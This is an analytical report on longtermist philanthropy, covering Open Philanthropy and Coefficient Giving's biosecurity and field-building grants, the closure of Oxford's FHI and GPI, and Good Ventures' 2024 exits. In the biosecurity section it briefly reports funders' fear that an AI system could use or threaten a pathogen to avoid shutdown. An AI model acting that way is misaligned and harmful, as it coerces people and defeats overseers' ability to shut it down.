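Advances in AI made the biosecurity programme's work more urgent. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were approaching risk thresholds for helping to design biological weapons. A good AI adviser could replace some of the experts that a weapons programme needs. Snyder-Beattie's interviewer suggested that weapons work that once took the Soviet Union thousands of people might eventually take dozens, and Snyder-Beattie agreed this was troubling.

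To make a weapon, an attacker with good advice still has to obtain physical materials and do difficult laboratory work. DNA screening can still stop someone who already has good instructions, which makes it more valuable. Snyder-Beattie wanted to put his plan in place within two and a half years, partly because he thought even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development justified moving that quickly.

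Some funders also fear that an AI system could itself use, or threaten to use, a pathogen to avoid being shut down. Respirators might help even before an attack by making the threat less effective. This is a much more speculative reason to buy them than the risk from terrorists or states. Coefficient Giving (2026) gave both possibilities, along with mirror bacteria, as reasons to "spend more and spend faster".

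#### Which cause gets the credit?

A test of whether a language model can help make a virus could count as either AI safety or biosecurity. When SecureBio received $37,000 to compare AI models with teams of human virologists, the funder filed the grant under AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. A $2.17 million grant to Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risks in general, is on a biosecurity list published by Good Ventures but is labeled as AI.

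Counting grants by their tags can also overstate biosecurity funding. SecureBio's $4 million for general support is tagged as biosecurity, but SecureBio also tests AI models and advises US officials on the results. The money can pay for either kind of work.

These grants matter more for understanding the work than for the overall split. In Coefficient Giving's reported 2025 total for AI, biosecurity and field-building, moving $10 million from AI to biosecurity would raise biosecurity's share from 16% to 18%.

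### Why biosecurity's share fell

Biosecurity's share of the money for biosecurity, AI and field-building fell from 38% in 2017–2019 to 15% in 2024, mostly because AI funding grew. If biosecurity funding had stayed at $41 million, its share would still have dropped to 20%, so growth in AI and field-building funding accounts for about four-fifths of the fall, or two-thirds after adjusting for inflation. The rest reflects lower biosecurity funding, though part of that drop may appear only because the 2024 figure covers a narrower set of donors.

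Secret grants are a weak explanation for the fall in biosecurity's share of funding. Funders have good reason to hide some biosecurity grants, but the $65 million for 2025 is Coefficient Giving's own total and does not depend on its public list of grants. For biosecurity to have kept its old share that year, Coefficient Giving would have had to leave about another $150 million out of that total, more than twice what it reported.

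A shortage of projects is a more plausible explanation. Snyder-Beattie said very few of his team's grants came from applications. Staff usually had to design a project and then recruit someone to run it, and they often knew of only one suitable person. Simulations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round also found few uses for extra biosecurity money.

But the funder can create projects if it tries, and the earlier shortage was probably due in part to too few grantmakers and too little effort to find founders. Emily Oehlsen took charge of the programme in mid-2024, and its grants more than doubled the following year. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give over $100 million that year, and it had passed that total by September. It also noticed that people with exciting proposals were often too slow to ask for money.

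Snyder-Beattie gave a less flattering explanation, comparing effective altruists who rush towards AI to five-year-olds chasing a football. He was trying to recruit people at the time, so he had an interest in saying this. His own estimates are also consistent with giving much more to AI than to biosecurity. The 30% chance of extinction from AI that he used as an example is 10 to 30 times his estimate for biology, whereas Coefficient Giving gave only about five times as much to AI and field-building as to biosecurity in 2025. He argued that biosecurity could still be the better choice for an extra worker because it had fewer people and a clearer plan.

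## How much went to training people and building communities?

Biosecurity staff at Open Philanthropy often knew of only one person who could run a project they wanted to fund. Field-building is meant to fix such shortages. Open Philanthropy's programme paid for career advice, scholarships, courses, student groups, conferences, shared offices and media.

The programme grew quickly after Claire Zabel took it over in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had run it part-time. *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) reports commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021.

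### One programme, several names

Zabel's title calls the work effective altruism (EA) movement-building, while the grant database listed it as community growth until 2023, when the team adopted its capacity-building name. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noticed several EA organisations dropping longtermist language at about the same time. He was mildly against the change. He thought it might attract more resources to longtermist causes, but to the detriment of longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

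Open Philanthropy applied the capacity-building label to old grants as well, including $2.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2017, so anyone who combines an old copy of the database with a new one will see one cause disappear and another appear. Some field-building grants don't have the label. Open Philanthropy made two grants to CEA in 2019, totaling $4.5 million, and the larger one, for $2.8 million, is listed under "Other Areas".

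The switch to funds in late 2025 had a bigger effect. By July 2025 the capacity-building tag covered more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. CEA's grants now belong to the GCR Opportunities Fund, which has made over 250 grants worth more than $400 million, according to Longterm Wiki. The team gave over $150 million in 2025, but the fund's list for that year adds up to $85 million. At least $65 million of the team's grants must therefore be on the AI fund's list or on neither list.

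### What the money bought in 2022

On a list of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants, $72 million is tagged as field-building. The list omits a $26 million general support grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism that has 2022 in its title. Including that grant brings the total to $98 million, over a third more than the $72 million for AI on the same list. The table divides the $98 million by the purpose given in each grant's title.

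| Kind | Amount | Largest grants |
|---|---|---|
| General support | $37.4M | CEA, $26.0M; Effective Ventures Foundation, CEA's parent charity, $11.4M |
| Scholarships and student programmes | $16.6M | Atlas Fellowship, $6.8M; European Summer Program on Rationality, $4.7M |
| Offices and venues | $15.2M | Harvard Square coworking space, $8.9M; Lightcone Infrastructure, $4.5M |
| Regranting | $13.3M | EA Funds, $7.8M; its Infrastructure Fund, $4.9M |
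| Media | $4.7M | Should We Studio, for videos, $2.3M; *Asterisk* magazine, $0.7M |
| Career advice | $4.3M | 80,000 Hours: $3.0M for marketing, $1.3M for general support |
| Student and local groups | $4.0M | University Organizer Fellowship, $3.1M |
| Courses | $2.4M | BlueDot Impact, $2.0M |
| Events | $0.7M | Future Forum, a conference, $0.7M |

Even $98 million is probably too low. Zabel had committed over $65 million by about March 2022, but the listed grants dated January to March total at most $42 million, and that assumes CEA's grant was one of them.

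The sorting of grants into rows is also rough. CEA spends part of its general support on conferences and student groups, so the rows for those two understate their funding. Lightcone runs both the LessWrong forum and a venue in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts* lists another $3 million for Lightcone in October 2023, before Good Ventures withdrew from rationality groups. The $7.8 million for EA Funds was for both its Infrastructure Fund and its Long-Term Future Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds*, so some of it probably paid for AI research.

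CEA received $108 million in 22 listed grants between 2017 and 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records another $3.4 million from November 2023 that is not on the list.

### Why pay for people?

The usual argument for this spending is that one person can add more useful work by recruiting others than by working directly. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, compares doing a little useful work oneself with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for life. If someone gives up one year of a 30-year career to recruit a friend who then works for 30 years, the two of them do 59 years of work instead of 30.

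The calculation depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. If the friend would have joined the field six months later anyway, the recruiter has given up a year to gain half a year. Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team, collected stories of both large and small effects. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, would not exist without the MATS training programme. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had saved about six months. Bergal says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent.

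Zabel's case in 2022 also relied on money being plentiful. She thought most longtermist projects were short of suitable people, so her team tried to save people's time even if that cost more. Scholarships, for example, probably did less good per dollar than 80,000 Hours' advisers, but they took very little of anyone's time. Her team also spent less effort evaluating grants, because she expected most of what it wanted to fund to meet Open Philanthropy's funding bar. By the end of the year, FTX had collapsed and Open Philanthropy was raising that bar.

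She warned against reading much into the totals because she thought the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among those worth funding.

### What the surveys found

Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 to learn what had led them there. For the 2020 survey, advisers in areas such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers looked unusually valuable, preferably ones who had come to notice since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 replied. Advisers then weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. Some advisers worked for organisations covered in the survey.

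Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports a survey in which respondents rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and groups by how much each had increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, books and other content 20% to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10% to 20%. In one question that also let people name individuals, conversations with particular people received about 30%. Before the survey, staff had thought a few efforts might prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but respondents spread the credit much more evenly.

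Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40% to 55% of the credit given to groups. That may partly reflect whom the advisers knew, since 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, according to Rose.

The 2023 survey asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In Bergal's account, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. The most common answers, along with three training programmes, were:

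| Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% |

Student groups look very cheap on these figures. Student and local groups together received about 4% of the 2022 money directly, while the Atlas Fellowship received 7%. But the survey mostly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022, and few of the school students who attended Atlas in 2022 could have started a career by 2023. The low score for MATS has the same problem because the programme was new.

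Both surveys started from people who were already doing well, so they don't show how many students joined a group and then did nothing further, or disliked it and left. In 2023 some names also came from the organisations whose influence the survey was measuring, and respondents knew that a major funder of those organisations was asking. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of this. The results are good evidence that groups and advice mattered to many people in the field, but a funder can't use them to work out how many extra people each dollar brought in.

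### From effective altruism to AI

In 2022 Zabel could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more on several kinds of outreach, including groups and courses that recruited people specifically for AI safety. That July she wrote a memo, later published as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), about whether to keep looking for effective altruists or to reach other people. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, she argued for talking about concrete dangers from AI, because effective altruist or longtermist philosophy may put off talented people who already worry about those dangers.

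In 2024 the programme replaced its general call for outreach projects with two new ones, one of them for AI alone. Rose and Bergal, in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, justified the AI call on the grounds that AI might transform civilisation in the coming decades. The other call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*, still covered broader work. Bergal gives a further reason in her essay, which is that many people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, but newcomers now more often come to it directly.

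FTX's collapse had also hurt effective altruism's reputation, though this seems a weaker explanation. Respondents quoted in *Update on cause area focus working group* rated the damage at 4.5 out of 10 on average. Nearly all wanted funders to keep paying the organisers of effective altruist groups, and most also wanted generous funding for AI safety community-building.

General community-building kept much of its funding. CEA received $23.2 million in May 2024, nearly as much as its large 2022 grant. The AI programmes also grew. BlueDot Impact, for example, received $2.0 million in 2022 and a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025.

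In December 2024 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of effective altruist student groups to CEA, which already trained and advised their organisers, but kept funding AI safety groups itself. It also stopped paying undergraduate organisers, who had typically received $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. Such pay was unusual on campus, and staff did not want students to have to defend it while explaining unfamiliar ideas. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone replied that turning down cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Another reader pointed out that students who need a paid job could no longer afford to organise.

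In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed support for most AI safety student groups to Kairos. Staff said then, as they had at the earlier handover to CEA, that their opinion of student groups had not changed. In a grant database, though, many small grants to organisers will be replaced by a few large ones to CEA and Kairos.

Some people doubt that training more people is wise if powerful AI is close. A reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year might never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answered that many people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon mainly weakens the case for reaching school students. She accepts that recruitment can do harm by bringing in the wrong people, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, but thinks the benefits have been much larger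 than the harm.

### If AI training counts as AI

Open Philanthropy has filed the same programme under both capacity building and AI. The May 2024 MATS grant is tagged as capacity building, but an earlier $1.5 million grant to the same nonprofit, from November 2022, is tagged as AI. Of CEA's workspaces, the Harvard Square space counts as field-building, a $5.3 million biosecurity coworking space as biosecurity, and a $250,000 AI safety office at Harvard as AI.

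In 2022, about $10 million of the AI grants paid for training, fellowships and similar work. Counting those grants as field-building instead would raise its share of the money for the two causes only modestly, from 58% to 64%.

By 2025 the choice mattered far more, because the capacity-building team worked mostly on AI. If the team's $150 million is all inside the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for AI safety, security and field-building, the two ways of counting give:

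| Rule | AI | Field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training counts as AI | $351M (84%) | $0 | $65M (16%) |
| AI training counts as field-building | $201M (48%) | $150M (36%) | $65M (16%) |

The assumption is a little too strong, because the team still supported some general community-building. If $30 million of its grants went to such work and were not part of the $351 million, AI's share would be 79% under the first rule and 52% under the second. The choice of rule would still change AI's share by 27 percentage points, which is much larger than the usual measurement error.

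Between 2017–2019 and 2025, the combined share of the money for these three causes that went to AI and field-building rose by 22 points. AI's share rose about 11 points, from 37%, and field-building's rose about 12, from 24%. So about half of what looks like a shift to AI when the two are counted together was a shift to training people for it. This split is approximate because the two periods cover different sets of donors.

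## What happened to the research institutes that longtermist donors paid for?

Longtermist donors also paid researchers, mostly at Oxford, to study which problems recruits should work on. By the end of 2025, both of the Oxford institutes they had supported no longer existed, nor did a related foundation and two research teams inside Open Philanthropy.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study "big-picture questions for human civilization". Its initial term was three years, but it lasted 19. FHI tried to protect its staff from ordinary academic pressures, and they did early work on existential risk, AI alignment and digital minds.

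Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), totaling $20.4 million. A 2017 grant included £1 million for FHI's reserves, which then stood at about £327,000. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy promised up to £13.4 million over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* called this the largest donation in its Faculty of Philosophy's history. Elon Musk also gave FHI money, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

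The full 2018 award was worth roughly $17.5 million, at about $1.30 to the pound, but part of it depended on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, and its grant list never showed a higher figure, so FHI probably never received the last $5 million.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. A likely reason is that the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring. According to FHI's closing statement, the freeze began in 2020, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI did not close for lack of donor interest. In 2021, Open Philanthropy still recommended $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career researchers, according to Good Ventures.

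The faculty's account of the dispute is missing, and all the detailed complaints come from FHI's side. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes a final report by FHI researcher Anders Sandberg, which described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty. Oxford's statement, reproduced in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, thanked the researchers but did not explain the decision. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls FHI one of the quirkiest academic institutes in the world, which may help explain why it clashed with a philosophy faculty.

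### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in January 2018. Its philosophers and economists, and later psychologists, studied how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. They wrote about the ethics of the distant future, tiny chances of enormous benefits, and when donors should spend their money. GPI also tried to interest other academics in these questions through workshops, lectures and fellowships.

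GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* shows that the funder later raised its first grant to £2.4 million. The money was for three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

These are Open Philanthropy's largest grants to the two institutes:

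| Institute | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2017 | $2.0M | Reserves and junior staff |
| FHI | July 2018 | $12.3M | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy |
| FHI | 2021 | $3.1M | Early-career researchers, over two years |
| GPI | February 2018 | $3.1M | First staff and office, over five years |
| GPI | 2020 | $3.3M | More research fellows |
| GPI | June 2021 | $3.3M | General support, over four years |
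| GPI | August 2022 | $2.3M | General support, over two years |
| GPI | 2023 | $2.5M | Operating costs |
| GPI | October 2023 | $3.1M | General support |

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing statement. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) shared offices with both institutes, but its *Trustees' Report* (2025) mentions only that they had ceased operations.

GPI may have closed for lack of money. Its June 2021 grant would have run out at about the time it closed, and Open Philanthropy lists no grant to GPI after October 2023. But those dates would also fit a decision by GPI's leaders to stop when their existing funding ended.

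A dispute like the one that ended FHI seems less likely at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* names three philosophers who joined between August 2021 and January 2022, when FHI could not hire. GPI published new research agendas in November 2024, eight months before it closed. Its staff may not have expected the closure, or they may have wanted to leave other researchers a list of open questions. Without a statement from GPI, Oxford or the donors, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

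### Cambridge and the Forethought Foundation

Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Its researchers study particular threats, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, more than how to rank them. Cambridge later made the centre part of the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity.

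William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018. It was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked closely with GPI and shut down in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation* records a grant of about $349,000 to promote academic research on global priorities.

In mid-2024 MacAskill, Max Dalton and Tom Davidson started a new group, also called Forethought, which took over some of the old foundation's operations. It studies how society should handle very advanced AI. Two wealthy donors had given it enough money to last until about March 2026, and it was looking for another $1 million to $2 million. MacAskill seems to have changed subjects, since he kept a research group and found new donors for it.

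### About 1% to 2% of the money

Global priorities research received at least $21 million between 2015 and 2025. That includes $17.6 million from Open Philanthropy to GPI, about $2.6 million that private donors promised to GPI, and Open Philanthropy's grant to the Forethought Foundation. Adding all of FHI's money from Open Philanthropy brings the total to $41 million, but this overstates the field's funding because FHI also worked on AI safety and biosecurity. Neither total includes money from Forethought's recent donors or the salaries of Open Philanthropy's own researchers.

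Estimating the share requires a total for longtermist giving. The yearly figures from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the SFF, the estimate for 2017–2019, and Musk's 2015 gift add up to about $1.4 billion, but four years lack a full figure. If each of those years matched the 2017–2019 average of $120 million, the total would be about $1.9 billion. This excludes Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift because the Future of Life Institute passed on only a small part of it.

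Global priorities research therefore received about 1% of longtermist giving, or 2% if all of FHI is counted. The total for longtermist giving could easily be wrong by half a billion dollars, but the lower estimate would still be between 0.9% and 1.5%.

Open Philanthropy filed its first three grants to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) under "Other Areas" and the next three under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Counting only the grants under the second label leaves out $9.7 million, more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave GPI.

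### What a better ranking of causes is worth

The argument for this research is that a better ranking of causes can improve every later grant. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and can support two causes. Cause A does 10 units of good per $1 million. Cause B has an 80% chance of doing 5 and a 20% chance of doing 20, so its expected value is 8. With no other information, the funder gives everything to A and does 1,000 units of good.

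Now suppose that $1 million of research would reveal how good B is. There is an 80% chance that the funder learns A is better and does 990 units of good with the remaining $99 million, and a 20% chance that it switches to B and does 1,980 units. The average is 1,188 units, which is 188 more than the funder could expect without the research.

Research seldom settles a question so clearly, and funders don't always act on it. Suppose that if B is better, there is only a 10% chance that the researchers discover this and persuade the funder to switch. The average then falls to about 1,010 units, only slightly more than 1,000. If the chance is below about 5%, the funder should skip the research and give the $1 million to A. The example also ignores diminishing returns, which would make moving all the money to B less valuable.

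The funder in this example spends 1% of its budget on research, close to the share that longtermist donors spent. Whether they spent too much or too little depends mostly on how often the findings could change their grants.

### Did the findings change any grants?

There is little sign that GPI's findings changed how Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, divided its money. Open Philanthropy had chosen AI and biosecurity by March 2016, almost two years before GPI opened. The reasons it gave for reviewing its split in late 2022 did not include new research on priorities.

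Some GPI papers gave reasons for caution about longtermist giving. In "High Risk, Low Reward", David Thorstad challenged the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Longtermist giving still grew quickly afterwards. Funders may have read these papers and found them unconvincing. If so, the research still tested their assumptions, but it did not redirect their money.

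Open Philanthropy's own researchers also had trouble influencing the split. Its GCR Cause Prioritization team ended around mid-2025 without a public announcement. The team's former head told a forum user who asked about this that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". The team did little of what most people would call cause prioritisation. Programme staff had better contacts and knew more about their subjects, so the team mostly helped with their projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants.

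The former head thought a separate team worked better in global health, where researchers can learn from a new literature and build numerical models. Leaders of the catastrophic-risk work did not expect the team to answer their most important strategic questions, and thought its members could do more good elsewhere. Another team, Worldview Investigations, ended later in 2025 because its members had left for other jobs. These changes left few people in the catastrophic-risk programmes doing only research.

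Ozzie thought the strategy behind catastrophic-risk giving still needed more study, and did not know who else could take on the larger projects. Another reader answered that closing one team was weak evidence that Open Philanthropy now did less prioritisation. The former head similarly said that choosing grants in these areas involves much of the same research.

Forethought's *Donate* argues for funding researchers by citing Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others who wrote about existential risk and AI when almost nobody else did. It credits them with prompting much of today's work. The example is strong, because Open Philanthropy might not have considered AI in 2014 without their writing. But Forethought picked a success while asking for donations, and nobody has counted the early ideas that led nowhere.

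Research can also influence grants through the people who make them, which a tally of cited papers would miss. FHI's list of key papers includes one by Nick Beckstead on refuges from catastrophe and one by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie went on to run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. Beckstead, who therefore had a connection to FHI, investigated Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the institute, as well as its first grant to GPI.

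### Slow research and short timelines

Academic publishing is slow. GPI released *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, as a working paper in September 2019, according to the EA Forum, but it didn't appear in an academic book until 2025. The delay matters less for funders than for academics, because anyone could read the working paper in the meantime. Building an academic field takes even longer. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with creating a community of interested philosophers and economists during GPI's first few years. Their students could take many more years to influence large donors.

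Delay does more harm if transformative AI may arrive soon, as Coefficient Giving's leaders now believe. If the funder in the example above has spent half its money by the time the researchers finish, the gain from switching causes halves. The research then needs about a 10% chance of changing the decision, rather than 5%, to be worth its cost. Direct work on AI safety avoids this delay because it doesn't depend on a funder changing its mind.

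But funders with short timelines also plan to spend much more, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026. At that scale, a research team that works fast could be worth many times its cost even if it only slightly improves how a funder divides its money.

Forethought thinks AI may advance very quickly, so researchers should study the problems this would create. It thinks most existing work focuses on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and neglects other problems, such as a small group using AI to seize power. It also argues that good ideas can now have an effect sooner, because people in government and at AI companies are looking for them.

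### Where the work moved

Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work moved to independent groups. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive* names the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as an FHI spin-off. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI reported its largest group of year-long visitors so far and a new London office. Alumni of its programmes took jobs at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. FHI noted in its closing statement that AI companies and government agencies now study questions that one philosophy department had barely had room for.

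Forethought is the closest successor to the Oxford institutes. It published more than 20 papers in its first year, including one on how AI might compress a century of progress into a decade. It argues that donors should try to bring about an excellent future, not only prevent catastrophes. Joe Carlsmith, a former adviser at Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, recommended it partly because it could notice when the ranking of priorities was wrong. Good Ventures became more open to broad strategy research in 2025.

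Forethought reports that its papers were one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of problems, which put extreme concentration of power second. This is a clearer effect on priorities than any described in GPI's closing statement, but it concerns career advice rather than grants, and Forethought reported it while raising money.

The new groups do not replace everything GPI did. GPI employed people who doubted that existential risk was as important as the institute's donors believed, and Thorstad also wrote a paper against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. A group set up to study the arrival of superintelligent AI is less likely to hire someone who thinks it won't arrive.

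## Which areas did Good Ventures leave in 2024, and why?

Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not end any whole programme, and it generally planned to give more to its existing areas. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision, but Berger (2024) warned in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would limit which grants they could recommend.

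Five per cent of the $575 million that Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 is about $29 million, across all causes including animal welfare. That figure understates the change because it leaves out causes that Good Ventures refused to enter, which had no grants to end, and money that Open Philanthropy had already withdrawn. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.59 million over two years for the LessWrong forum and exploratory projects, plus a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

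Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial. Habryka had also called the change huge, which Berger considered a matter of judgment.

### Piecing together the list

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas. Some grantees described their losses later that year in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The table combines their answers with public statements by Berger, Moskovitz and Habryka.

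| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures left or stayed out | Longtermist? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Strong: Berger named it | Mostly |
| Rationality community-building | Strong: Habryka reported the exit and Moskovitz defended it | Yes |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy | Strong: Coefficient Giving later confirmed it | Yes |
| Broad research on humanity's future | Moderate: Habryka suspected it, and Berger's 2025 statement implies it | Yes |
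| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Weak: only Habryka listed it | For some donors |
| Wild animals | Strong: grantees reported losing support | Mostly not |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp | Strong: grantees reported losing support | Mostly not |

The rationality community is a loose network of people, centred on LessWrong, who try to reason better. Many of them worry about AI. Habryka named Lightcone and the European Summer Program on Rationality among the organisations that had lost access to funding. Their 2022 grants, including the two-year award listed in Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, were about 9% of Open Philanthropy's listed field-building money that year. The exit from rationality groups could therefore have come close to the 10% limit on its own, although the share in 2024 may have been quite different.

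Leaf, which works with school students, was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at minors. That decision may have been separate from Good Ventures' withdrawal from other areas.

### Attention, conviction and reputation

Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly while trying to give fast enough to spend down its fortune. Each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than it had planned, and it wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. It also said the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities.

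Moskovitz went further in his replies to readers of Berger's post. He said he had thought for a long time about whether to help insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and was still not convinced. Such grants cost little, but each one took energy, and he preferred to leave them to someone who felt strongly about the subject.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later. In 2019 he funded a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. A public clarification helped only a little.

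Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent fund to make the more unusual grants. His team told him, correctly in his view, that critics would still hold him responsible. He had also tried to avoid only the grants that would cause trouble, but he could not predict well enough which ones would, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let its staff decide. He said of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it seemed likely to do good.

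Habryka thought that talk of limited attention was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value some of the work and wanted to avoid anything strange or bad for their reputations. Moskovitz at first agreed with part of this and said such work also hurt effective altruism. For example, he feared that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He withdrew his agreement after readers took it to mean that he cared only about public relations.

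Other readers doubted that the exits would protect anyone's reputation. One pointed out that most of the hostile press coverage had been about FTX or AI risk, and that Good Ventures was still funding work on AI risk. Moskovitz expected to keep getting negative attention, but thought less exposure would reduce it. Habryka argued that openness to strange ideas had attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz thought they would probably have come anyway.

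Reputation clearly mattered, but so did Moskovitz's belief in each cause. He said he had cut areas that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential". He was willing to put up with some pain for causes he believed in, such as political work, which he continued to fund in 2024 although he was anxious about retaliation. Limited attention is a weaker explanation for the choice of areas, because a few grants for digital minds should not take more of a donor's time than a large AI safety programme. It better explains why the exits were so broad. Habryka complained that organisations could lose money for their AI work because they also did something on the excluded list. Moskovitz answered that he could not get to know every grantee, so he needed simple, broad rules.

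Moskovitz also hoped that other donors would take over. When FTX appeared, he thought more large donors would follow, and after it collapsed he became preoccupied with finding them. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software and on Lightspeed Grants partly to attract such donors, but he said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

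Open Philanthropy responded to the exits by speeding up its plans to advise other donors. Moskovitz decided to give critics fewer details to argue over. He later left the forum, which led MacAskill, in *William MacAskill's Shortform*, to draft a post praising Good Ventures.

### Who replaced the money?

Lightcone survived mainly on gifts from individuals. Its three largest funders had been Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the SFF. FTX had collapsed, and Lightcone had returned about half of what the fund had given it. Tallinn and an organisation linked to the SFF had helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate. In return, Lightcone would receive only half of any future grants the SFF recommended for it, until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million.

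Lightcone roughly estimated that this left it with one-sixth of its 2022 funding. If each of the three funders had supplied a third, losing two of them removed two-thirds, and the SFF halving its share removed another sixth. Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million, only partly because of Good Ventures.

Buterin and McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. In 2025 Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations on top of its income from renting out its Berkeley venue, and it raised almost exactly that. For 2026 it wanted about $2 million and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, just above that minimum.

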